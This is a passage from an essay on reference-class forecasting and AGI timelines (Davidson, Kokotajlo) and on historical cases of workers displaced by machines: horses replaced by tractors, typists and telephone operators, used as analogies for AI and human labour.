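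Tournament forecasters still have to choose a reference class. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), Manheim, who was named a superforecaster for his accuracy, gives examples where this is hard. When Tesla shares stood at $1,800, they had traded between $200 and $1,000 for nine-tenths of the previous year, so that record was a poor guide to the next six months. Few companies' shares had risen ninefold in a year, and those companies had little in common with Tesla. Manheim would instead look at the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move. He reports that by doing this for tournament questions about asset prices, he easily beat superforecasters who had built their own models from past prices.

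Manheim found no such shortcut for the survival of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Kim could be compared with North Korean men of 37, with his own male relatives, or with dictators of small nuclear states who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons program, a class with one member. Manheim concludes that every reference class depends on some model of how the world works, and that a forecaster should consult several.

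Kahneman gives similar advice, which he attributes to Flyvbjerg. Forecasters should look at the statistics for more than one class, and if the classes disagree, "you need to do some more thinking." For the Edinburgh tram, three candidate classes gave 44, 57 and 66 percent. All of them implied that the promoters' eventual 15 percent was far too low, so the choice among them mattered less than the decision to ignore them all. Horses, typists and farmers disagree more than that, so on Kahneman's advice, a forecaster who compares them should go on to investigate the causes.

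### Davidson's estimate for advanced AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used several reference classes to estimate when artificial general intelligence would arrive. He defined this as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. To limit the information behind his forecast, he imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and afterwards heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they had not yet succeeded.

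Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and after *n* failures it gives the next trial a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 failed years, the chance of success is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent within 16 years. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

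Davidson's remedy was to choose the first year's chance, *p*, separately. In his simplest version, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

His central value for *p* was 1/300. After 64 years of failure the chance for the next year is therefore 1 in 364. The chance of 16 further failures in a row is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 363/379. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 16/379, or about 4 percent.

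Davidson used reference classes to estimate *p*. One class was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another class was technology that transforms work and society. He used invented figures to show how a class yields a value of *p*. For example, if researchers solved a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, *p* would be about 1/61. He eventually favored a range for *p* from 1/1000 to 1/100, based on four classes. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

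He also tried counting trials by the growth in researchers' total working time or in computing power. Both were rising quickly, so the next 16 years would add many trials relative to the number so far, which raised his estimate of the chance of success by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low *p* | Central *p* | High *p* | High *p*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
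| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final estimate, Davidson combined the three ways of counting and assigned an initial 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the central estimates of the probability of AGI as 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. The plausible ranges were 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

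Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's figures to decide how much evidence a bolder forecast would need. His own estimates for transformative AI were more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He considered the gap between his estimates and Davidson's modest. That is fair for 2036, but his figure for 2060 was nearly four times Davidson's.

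If 2026 ends without AGI in Davidson's sense, his simplest formula with *p* = 1/300 gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6 percent, of AGI in the ten years to 2036. The formula's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 will then have fallen by more than a third in six years. Over the same period, the strongest models came to match human experts on many computer tasks.

The formula's estimate moves the wrong way because it changes only with each additional year without success. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought that ignoring other evidence made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. It now makes them too low. He had always intended the result as a starting point to be updated with other evidence, and the evidence since then strongly supports higher figures.

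A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022), a summary of Davidson's framework, objected to its starting point. The commenter argued that research has no clear-cut first trial, and that the probability of success on one could not sensibly determine the probabilities for all later trials. Davidson had partly anticipated this. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the results agreed to within a factor of two. This supports his choice of formula but not his value of *p*, which matters more than any other input.

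### The argument over the term "outside view"

Davidson's estimate is an outside view in Kahneman's sense, because it comes from classes of past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks most of what people call the outside view does not fit that sense. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) reports hearing the phrase used for extending a trend, averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction, among other things. He estimates that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

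Kokotajlo's main objection is that people use the name "outside view" both for reference class forecasting and for a hunch that something sounds too strange, which makes the hunch seem scientific. Experiments and tournaments support reference class forecasting when there are plenty of similar cases, but they don't support the hunch. He begins with someone who told him that people must use outside view considerations to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would need a long record of past takeoffs to be useful.

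He recommends that forecasters stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they used, such as "reference class forecasting," "trend extrapolation" or "analogy." He describes analogy as a reference class held to lower standards. He does not object to reference classes themselves, and cites Davidson's four reference classes as a proper use.

One reviewer agreed that people should say what they mean but thought a permanent ban on the term "outside view" went too far, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes to drop them. The reviewer had often found the distinction between inside and outside views useful, and said that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan that tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer suggested that listeners could ask what the speaker meant instead. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible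 but stood by his own. He thought the disagreement depended on how the ban worked in practice, and suggested polling the community.

Another commenter accepted that the phrase "outside view" could oversell an argument, but kept using it for reasoning that looks at patterns, as opposed to inside-view reasoning, which looks at mechanisms. In this view, neither is better in general. The distinction is real but looser than Kahneman's. It would count "farmers found other work, so programmers will too" as an outside view, while Kahneman's would count it as an analogy, without the statistical support that 46 railways provide. Kokotajlo is right that this difference matters, whichever term people use.

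### From many railways to one workforce

Flyvbjerg says his method works best for projects that are new to the people running them but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first tram. Choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technology, and a forecast from past cases may miss unprecedented outcomes. Forecasts about AI that replaces workers in nearly every use would have both problems.

Flyvbjerg's rule for adjusting a forecast also causes trouble outside the kind of project it was designed for. It allows project managers to depart from the class only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. He told the tram inquiry that he had never seen such an adjustment prove justified. The rule is a useful check on railway forecasts, because nearly every promoter believes their own project is special. Edinburgh's promoters wrongly thought their contracts removed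 risks that had hurt other trams.

Under the same rule, a labor forecaster could not treat AI as different from earlier machines until the difference had shown up in the data. An American who followed the rule in 1900 would have predicted that the number of horses would grow. The rule protects against people who wrongly think their case is special, but it also misses the few cases that are special.

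The railway figures also show that projects in a good reference class can still go badly wrong. About 6 percent of the light rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied overran by 143 percent or more. They could estimate how common such extremes are only because they had 63 projects, and a forecaster with three cases could not.

Some of these habits transfer. A forecaster can list several past cases before arguing from any of them, and rate how similar each is to the present case before checking which conclusion the ratings favor. This guards against choosing cases selectively, as Edinburgh's promoters did, but it does not supply the missing cases. Even with structured analogies, Green and Armstrong's experts were wrong more often than right.

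Manheim expects that, in difficult fields, combining reference classes with causal understanding will work better than only searching for a better class. His method for asset prices depends on knowing what options prices measure. The equivalent for horses is finding out why people kept buying more of them through sixty years of steam power and then stopped.

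## Horses: a worker replaced in nearly every use

New technology had been saving horse labor for about a century and a half before the number of horses fell. Until about 1900, each improvement took some jobs from horses but created more work for them elsewhere. Engines then improved until they could do almost all the remaining jobs, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 88 percent between 1915 and 1960.

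### Canals, railways and the demand for horses

Britain's great period of canal building began around 1750. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart. This made carriage cheaper, and people sent so many more goods that England went on using at least as many horses as before. Anyone who assumed a fixed amount of freight would have expected canals to leave most cart horses idle.

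Railways were a harder test, because a locomotive needed no horse. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, shortly before the railway opened, and by 1833 only one did. But passengers and goods still had to get to the stations. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, quoted in *Horse drawn society* (2008), wrote that without carriages and carts "the railways would have been like stranded whales." Railway companies bought horses themselves, at rising prices. In 1872 the London and South Western paid £54 17s for the kind of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to Victorian Web.

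The locomotive was a narrow substitute, a technology that replaces a worker in some tasks and leaves others open. It replaced horses on long journeys but made their short ones more valuable, because more freight at the station meant more carts in the surrounding streets.

### How engines took over the remaining jobs

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces how the tractor displaced the farm horse in the United States. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines modeled on steam plows. They could plow, harrow and drive stationary equipment with a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn or power a machine towed behind them, so a farmer who bought one had to keep horses too. In a 1915 sales booklet, the tractor maker International Harvester told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, which was a fair description of the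 tractors of 1915.

Over the next 25 years, manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. In 1917 Henry Ford's Fordson became the first mass-produced tractor. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first that could work among growing row crops, and one of the first with a power takeoff, a shaft through which the engine drives a towed machine. In 1932 Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tires on its new tractors. Rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling, previously a job for horses, and let farmers drive them between distant fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall made up 38 percent of sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything. Gross, an economist at Harvard Business School, likewise found that tractors spread only to a limited range of farms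 until they could do more kinds of work.

Farms did not switch all at once. Olmstead and Rhode give the share of American farms with each source of power:

| Year | Horses or mules only | Both | Tractors only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 53.0% | 18.6% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| 1945 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 26.8% |
| 1950 | 30.5% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| 1954 | 17.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% | 24.7% |

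In 1940, tractors supplied about 65 percent of the pulling power on farms. Someone who counted farms could have missed how far tractors had replaced horses, because one tractor did the work of several horses and the bigger farms had bought tractors first.

Horse breeders had seen the change coming much earlier. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When this ratio falls, breeding pays less well. It dropped sharply in the late 1910s and early 1920s, and breeders responded quickly. By the mid-1920s the number of licensed stallions in the main breeding states was typically less than a third of the number ten years before. Horses and mules then made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power farmers acquired each year, except in the worst of the Depression. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5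 in 1935.

Breeders had largely given up on horses some twenty years before most farms could do without them, so the number of horses at work was a late indicator. In a human occupation, the equivalent early sign would be fewer people entering it, which can happen while total employment barely changes.

### Which animals the figures count

Estimates of the peak population range from 21 to 27 million animals, mostly because some leave out mules and others leave out animals that lived off farms, chiefly in towns. Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) contains a series often used in these arguments. She presents it as the whole equine population, but her 7.6 million for 1950 matches the number of horses and mules on farms in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the Census of Agriculture. Chest of Books' *Number And Value Of Horses* reproduces the 1900 census, which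 counted horses both on and off farms but listed mules separately. *Less Horses*, a 1940s newspaper item, gives the number of horses on farms, excluding mules.

| Year | Number | Animals counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.2 million | Horses, on and off farms | Chest of Books |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | Horses and mules on farms | Kilby |
| 1910 | 27.5 million | Horses and mules, on and off farms | Victorian Web |
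| 1915 | 21.4 million | Horses on farms | *Less Horses* |
| 1915 | 26.5 million | Horses and mules on farms | Kilby |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | Horses and mules on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1923 | 20.7 million | Horses and mules aged three or more, on farms | Olmstead and Rhode |

These figures are quite consistent. Kilby's series has 24.0 million horses and mules on farms in 1910, and Olmstead and Rhode report another 3.45 million horses elsewhere, which add up to the 27.5 million in Victorian Web. The two 1900 figures are close only by coincidence, because one leaves out about 3 million mules and the other leaves out about 3 million horses off farms, in towns and elsewhere. There were roughly 24.5 million horses and mules in total that year.

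The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 71 percent between 1915 and 1950 and by 88 percent between 1915 and 1960. Between 1900 and 1960, it fell by 86 percent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee pair a 1900 count of 21 million animals with a decline of nearly 88 percent, but that percentage matches the decline from the later peak.

Another published claim is that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but Kilby's figures show a fall of 60 percent, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. The number of horses off farms did fall by about 90 percent in less than twenty years, but earlier. Olmstead and Rhode's figures are 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Horses in towns mostly pulled loads and passengers along roads, which cars and trucks could do almost from the start. Farm horses did many different jobs, and it took decades to develop engines that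 could do them all.

The decline of horses and mules on farms accelerated in percentage terms, but the number lost per year stayed fairly steady. According to Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, numbers fell 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, 46 percent from 1940 to 1950 and 57 percent from 1950 to 1958, or about 3, 6 and 10 percent a year. Farms lost an average of between 500,000 and 700,000 animals a year in all three periods, and the percentages rose because fewer animals remained.

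Even these counts overstate how much work the animals still did. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days that year.

The horse population fell largely because owners stopped breeding replacements. Many kept their old animals after buying a tractor. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though by 1956 the share was almost half. Employers don't decide how many children people have, so a collapse in demand for labor would not shrink the human population in the same way. It would lower wages or raise unemployment instead.

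### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists who doubt that machines could make human work worthless often appeal to comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things by doing it than another worker or machine would. Even a worker who is worse than a machine at every task has a comparative advantage in something, so there is always some useful task for them to do, and this was also true of horses.

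Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But in the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. Now suppose a farmer has one of each, has three acres to plow every day, and can sell any amount of hauling.

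| Who plows | Share of tractor's day spent plowing | Share left for hauling | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor plows all three acres | 3/5 | 2/5 | 20 |
| Horse plows one acre, tractor plows two | 2/5 | 3/5 | 30 |

Keeping the horse gives the farmer 10 more ton-miles to sell each day. If the horse cost nothing to keep, the farmer would always keep it. But a horse has an upkeep cost, which is what it costs to keep a worker, human or animal, alive and working. The horse is worth keeping only if

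10 × *price of a ton-mile* > *daily upkeep*

If a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day at 10 cents a ton-mile, it brings in a dollar, and the farmer keeps it because its upkeep is only 60 cents a day. If the price drops to 5 cents, the horse brings in 50 cents and the farmer is better off without it, even though its comparative advantage in plowing hasn't changed.

A better tractor doesn't necessarily reduce the horse's physical contribution. If the tractor becomes twice as good at both jobs, the horse's acre frees a tenth of the tractor's day, enough to haul a tenth of 100 ton-miles, which is still 10. But once many farmers and carriers have good engines, the price of hauling falls, and those 10 ton-miles no longer cover the cost of keeping the horse. The horse also isn't worth keeping if the farmer can't find customers for the extra hauling, because it then frees only time that the tractor would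 spend parked.

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, wrote that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

For people, the equivalent of a horse's upkeep cost is the subsistence wage. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something useful to do alongside any machine, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

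### Why cheaper feed was not enough

Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep. A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and in 1915 American horses and mules consumed the output of 93 million acres of cropland. As tractors replaced them, that land became available for other uses and farm output grew, so crop prices fell, including the price of feed. The real price of hay dropped by about half between 1910 and 1930. Horses also became cheaper to buy. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after inflation.

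Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the tractor made draft animals, its main rival, more competitive in the short run. Many southern farmers kept mules partly for this reason. Only 1.3 percent of farms in the region that includes Alabama and Mississippi had tractors in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to keep cheap horses from competing with tractors in their own market.

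The value of a horse's work fell faster than the cost of keeping the horse, even though feed was getting cheaper too. This was partly because horses also need shelter, a vet and, above all, somebody's time. By 1944, according to USDA estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite, tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields and another 760 million hours that they would have spent looking after animals. Farmers still spent 792 million hours that year caring for about 12.6 million horses and mules, or roughly 63 hours per animal. Tractors did not make that time cheaper, and if anything it became more expensive as farm workers found better-paid jobs elsewhere.

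Feed prices could fall only so far, since land that had fed horses could feed cattle instead. Meanwhile, tractors kept improving. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to farm wages, account for 22 percent of the increase in tractor adoption between 1920 and 1960, and larger farms for 8 percent. Most of the rest reflects changes over time that they could not measure separately, including better design and the spread of information. Tractors also let farmers finish on time. A pair of horses might plow an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but fail to cover the whole farm before the season ended.

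Most earlier studies found that horses and tractors cost farmers about the same. Olmstead and Rhode think this showed only that the market for horses was working, not that the two were evenly matched, as some readers concluded. Horse prices fell until the existing animals were worth using, even though hardly anyone was paying to raise new ones. A similar comparison for workers could mislead in the same way. If people accepted lower pay to stay competitive with AI, their labor would seem to cost about as much as AI throughout the decline.

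The analogy between horses and people is weaker than it first appears. Tractors made feed cheap but did little to reduce the other costs of keeping a horse. AI might lower the price of nearly everything a person needs, so wages could fall a long way and still cover necessities. Whether wages would eventually fall too low depends on how fast they fall relative to prices, which we can't learn from the history of horses.

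### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, used horses to show a problem with how productivity is usually measured. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979) notes that the usual measure is output divided by the number of workers. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays about the same, output per horse rises every year even though horses are becoming less competitive. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe, since it can mean either that each one has better tools or that machines are doing more of the work without them.

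In the same article, Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses," because they can reason and vote. He expected technology to reduce the need for labor, but he thought governments could share out the remaining work and income. The American manufacturing work week had shrunk from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which he believed had absorbed much of the earlier displacement. He expected trouble largely because the work week then stopped shrinking.

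He made the comparison more pessimistically in 1983. In a newsletter article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he compared cutting wages to feeding horses less, which could not save a farmer from having to buy a tractor. He had argued in 1979 that a drastic wage cut would hold back labor-saving machines only for a while. The history of mules in the South supports this, as cheap animals delayed the tractor by some years but did not stop it.

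In a longer passage reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. By that account, a typist was like a horse, but a research scientist was not, at least yet. Present-day versions of the comparison usually drop the condition that the work follows instructions, because AI systems can now do much work that nobody could write out that way.

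Leontief's unemployment forecast did badly. When he published his best-known article in September 1982, American unemployment was above 10 percent, and he saw it rising chronically from one business cycle to the next. Instead, unemployment fell, and it has spent long periods at or below 5.5 percent since. According to the Conversable Economist, Leontief was closer to the truth about inequality, which did grow, but said too little about new industries and the jobs they create.

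Brynjolfsson and McAfee revived the comparison between horses and human workers in 2015. Economists use the term "lump of labor fallacy" for the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagined an economist in the early 1900s warning against a "lump of equine labor fallacy," shortly before engines proved the warning wrong. They therefore think economists who cite the fallacy in answer to every worry about automation are relying on past experience, which could become a poor guide for people, as it did for horses.

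They argued that for at least another decade people would keep large advantages over machines in dexterity, common sense and coming up with useful ideas. That decade has passed, and the claim about dexterity has held up fairly well. The claim about mental ability has not, now that AI models match experts on many computer tasks and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

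### Objections to the comparison

The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth argued in 2015 that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful tasks even after robots had become far more capable. DeLong, in *What would “peak human” look like?*, replied by substituting horses for workers in their sentences, to show that one could have said just as confidently a century ago that scarcity would persist and most horses would still have useful work. Mokyr and his coauthors came close to conceding that work might not cover a worker's upkeep, since they expected that some workers' wages might need a supplement and that governments might have to provide more food, housing and health care. Their argument is consistent with workers having useful tasks that pay too little to live on, which is roughly the position horses were in in 1925.

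DeLong also argues that people have so far done better than horses because every new source of power, from the watermill to the jet engine, needed something to steer it, and only a human brain could do that. The tractor replaced the horse but still needed a farmer to drive it. On this account, people should worry about machines that can do the steering themselves.

Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, argues that horses suffered because they were so specialized. They only exerted force, and a machine came along that did it better. Most low-paid jobs mix physical, mental and social skills, and workers who lose one can usually move to another. Horton lists occupations that pay close to a truck driver's wage of about $16 an hour, such as customer service, office clerk and construction labor, and finds many that need little retraining. An accountant on $36 an hour has few such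 options. Horton therefore compares accountants, rather than truck drivers, to the horses, though accountants are also better able to cope with a loss of income.

This is a good account of what happens when automation reaches one occupation at a time, but it depends on the neighboring jobs surviving. Many of the jobs on Horton's list, including customer service representatives, office clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers, are among those that AI now seems most likely to affect. Horton's argument is strongest for a displaced driver, who could still move into construction or maintenance. If robots later take on that work as well, versatility would help only as long as there was another kind of job to move to, as there was when horses moved from coaches to station carts.

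In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) makes the most detailed case against comparing human workers to horses. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to this with horses, since they were about a hundred times better at everything. He argues that AI is different because it may be worth a thousand people at software and only two at economics. When machines are much better at some tasks than others, adding more of them raises each person's physical output, because people can free the machines for the tasks they do best. Economists find that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes, and people and AI differ much more than those two groups do.

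The history of the tractor counts against the first part of this argument. Early tractors could plow but could not cultivate growing corn, so farms used both horses and tractors for decades. Engines were imperfect substitutes for horses throughout the period when breeders were giving up. The horse in the worked example is also an imperfect substitute, since the tractor is five times as good at plowing and ten times as good at hauling. The horse still loses its place when the price of hauling drops. Tabarrok accepts that higher physical output doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the goods people make may become so abundant that their prices fall further than output rises, but he thinks other forces will outweigh this.

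One of those forces is technology and capital. Better equipment has raised human productivity for centuries, and horses can't operate machines such as tractors. But horses gained from equipment too. A horse could move much more by pulling a barge from a towpath, farm implements improved, and breeders produced heavier and stronger animals. Horses stopped gaining when owners could earn more by investing in engines. According to Csorba, American farms had 2.6 million horse-drawn mowers in 1941 and 355,000 in 1956, while tractor-drawn mowers rose from 314,000 to 2.1 million. People could lose in the same way if companies got a better return from adding AI systems than from giving their staff better tools. Tabarrok's argument is right as long as new equipment still needs people to use it.

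Tabarrok's remaining argument is that people will own the AI systems and spend some of the proceeds on things that people make. This depends on who the owners are and whether they prefer human work when machines can do it more cheaply. He names circumstances in which his case would fail. The worst would be expensive robots with human-like abilities that took many jobs without adding much to technology or income. Another would be a world where people spent most of their income on status goods that only AI could make. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz have replied that human labor may well keep some value, as Tabarrok claims, and still be worth less than it costs to live.

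Horse numbers did partly recover, though not because horses returned to work. Kilby cites a survey that found 9.2 million horses in the United States in 2003, about three times the number of horses and mules on farms in 1960. Nearly all are kept for riding, racing and company, where a better engine is no substitute because the customer wants a horse. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect a similar preference for humans to protect people who coach, teach or serve drinks. The demand for horses in these uses took decades to grow and never came close to replacing the demand for their labor, and owners pay for the animals with income they earn elsewhere.

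## Typists: an occupation that shrank while employment grew

Hardly anyone in the United States now types for a living, just as hardly anyone plows with horses. But total employment kept growing while typing jobs disappeared, and most office workers now do their own typing.

### What typists and secretaries did

Before the typewriter, offices took down speech in shorthand. A trained writer could write about 100 words a minute, compared with about 30 in ordinary handwriting, but only other shorthand writers could read the result. According to Forked Lightning, the typewriter could match the speed of shorthand and produced pages that anyone could read, and a typist using carbon paper could make several copies at once. The first model to sell well, the Remington No. 2 of the 1870s, cost the equivalent of about $4,000 today.

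Each typewriter needed a typist, and businesses wanted far more records once records became cheap. Typists and secretaries held less than 0.5 percent of American jobs in 1900 and 3 percent in 1950. Economists would explain this growth by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a machine halves the labor in each page, and the price of a page halves as a result, an elasticity above one means that people want more than twice as many pages, so the work needs more people than before.

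By the middle of the century, a manager could hardly produce a document without a secretary. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* describes how a memo was produced. The manager dictated it, and the secretary took it down in shorthand, typed it, copied it, collated the copies, delivered them and filed one. The secretary also kept the manager's diary and answered the telephone. In the mid-1960s, clerical and administrative staff made up 15 to 18 percent of NASA's civil service workforce.

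### How the work went in stages

Computers removed these steps one at a time. The first word processors let a typist correct a page without retyping it, but the office still printed, copied and filed everything as before. Personal computers then put keyboards on managers' desks. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary in Britain, went on maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find that the bosses had started typing for themselves. Later, email replaced most copying and delivery, searchable files replaced the filing cabinet, and shared calendars replaced the secretary's desk diary.

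Computers made typing easy enough for managers to do themselves, along with booking their own travel and filing their own receipts. People still did the typing, but as a small part of other jobs. The typist is therefore a weaker precedent for machines replacing people than it appears from job counts alone. An AI system that drafts the letter itself is more like the tractor, which took over plowing.

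Manthorpe writes that the personal computer at first increased administrative employment, because companies needed more coordination as the economy boomed in the 1990s, although stenographers were already in terminal decline. Forked Lightning's figures show office jobs falling as a share of all jobs from 1980. Both accounts can be right if the number of office jobs grew for a time, but more slowly than total employment. Manthorpe gives no yearly counts that would confirm this.

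Forecasts at the time were wrong in both directions. A 1986 report from the US National Academies noted widespread claims that new office technology might soon make employment a rarity. The report itself argued that secretaries had lost few jobs to computers and would lose few in future, because their tasks were so varied and depended on personal relationships. People now make a similar argument about AI, that it will take over tasks but not whole jobs. The report's argument fitted the evidence in 1986, when managers were only beginning to do their own typing, but its prediction proved wrong over the next few decades.

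### How many jobs disappeared

The size of the loss depends on which jobs one counts, just as the decline of the horse depends on whether the figures include mules. Manthorpe, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that the United States had about 250,000 typists and word processors around 2000 and has about 45,000 now, a fall of 82 percent. The bureau also counted 1,785,430 secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023, about 1.1 percent of the workforce, excluding those in legal and medical offices.

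Manthorpe puts all clerical and secretarial workers at around 18 million in 1984, or roughly 18 percent of the workforce. Forked Lightning reports that the share in office and administrative support peaked at 12.7 percent in 1980, so the two sources must be counting different sets of jobs. Comparing the 18 percent with today's 1.1 percent would wrongly suggest that office work had almost vanished, because the 1.1 percent covers a narrower category.

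Manthorpe's percentages imply a workforce of about 100 million in 1984 and 160 million in 2023. Multiplying Forked Lightning's shares by those totals gives a rough number of office workers in each period.

| Category | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | 250,000 (around 2000) | 45,000 (now) | −82% |
| Office and administrative support, share of jobs | 12.7% (1980) | 6.8% (2022) | −46% |
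| Office and administrative support, number of people | about 13 million | about 11 million | about −15% |
| All workers | about 100 million | about 160 million | about +60% |

A forecaster could truthfully say that computers eliminated four-fifths of typist jobs, or that they reduced office employment by about a seventh over forty years.

Even the broadest of these categories may overstate the loss, because some of the work moved to jobs with other titles. Manthorpe argues that routine clerical work turned into jobs in human resources, compliance and business operations, still mostly held by women. This is plausible, but official job titles do not show how much of a compliance officer's work a secretary would once have done. Headline British statistics no longer list secretaries separately.

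The US census put all office workers under "clerks and copyists" until 1910, when it began counting stenographers and typists separately. It added secretaries to that group only in 1940. An occupation can therefore appear in or disappear from the statistics partly because the categories have changed.

### Telephone operators

These counts do not show what happened to the people who lost their jobs. There is much better evidence for telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traces how they fared when dial telephones arrived. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so roughly one in seven of the women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

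With a dial telephone, callers placed their own calls, and mechanical switches made the connection. AT&T, which ran most of the network, converted one city or exchange at a time, and each changeover took only minutes. The timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Researchers can compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not.

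Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census. They left larger cities out of the main analysis because those usually switched in pieces. To follow individual women, most of whom changed their names when they married, they used family trees from a genealogy website. This let them trace about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compare them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

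After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The switch made women who already had the job 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, and it made those over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who stayed in work moved into occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. These are averages over all operators, including the many who would have left anyway, so women who had wanted to make a career of it lost more.

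Younger women who entered the labor market after the switch did much better, and their employment rate stayed at about 40 percent. Among those aged 16 to 25 with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Typing was an important alternative, but more of them went into restaurant work, especially those under 21. The occupations they entered typically paid about 1 percent less than before the switch.

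The finding of no lasting job loss is uncertain. Operating had employed about 0.7 percent of all young women in this group before it disappeared, and the margin of error on their employment rate was about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. The best estimate is that other jobs made up for the whole loss, but the data cannot quite rule out that none did.

### Why there were other jobs for young women

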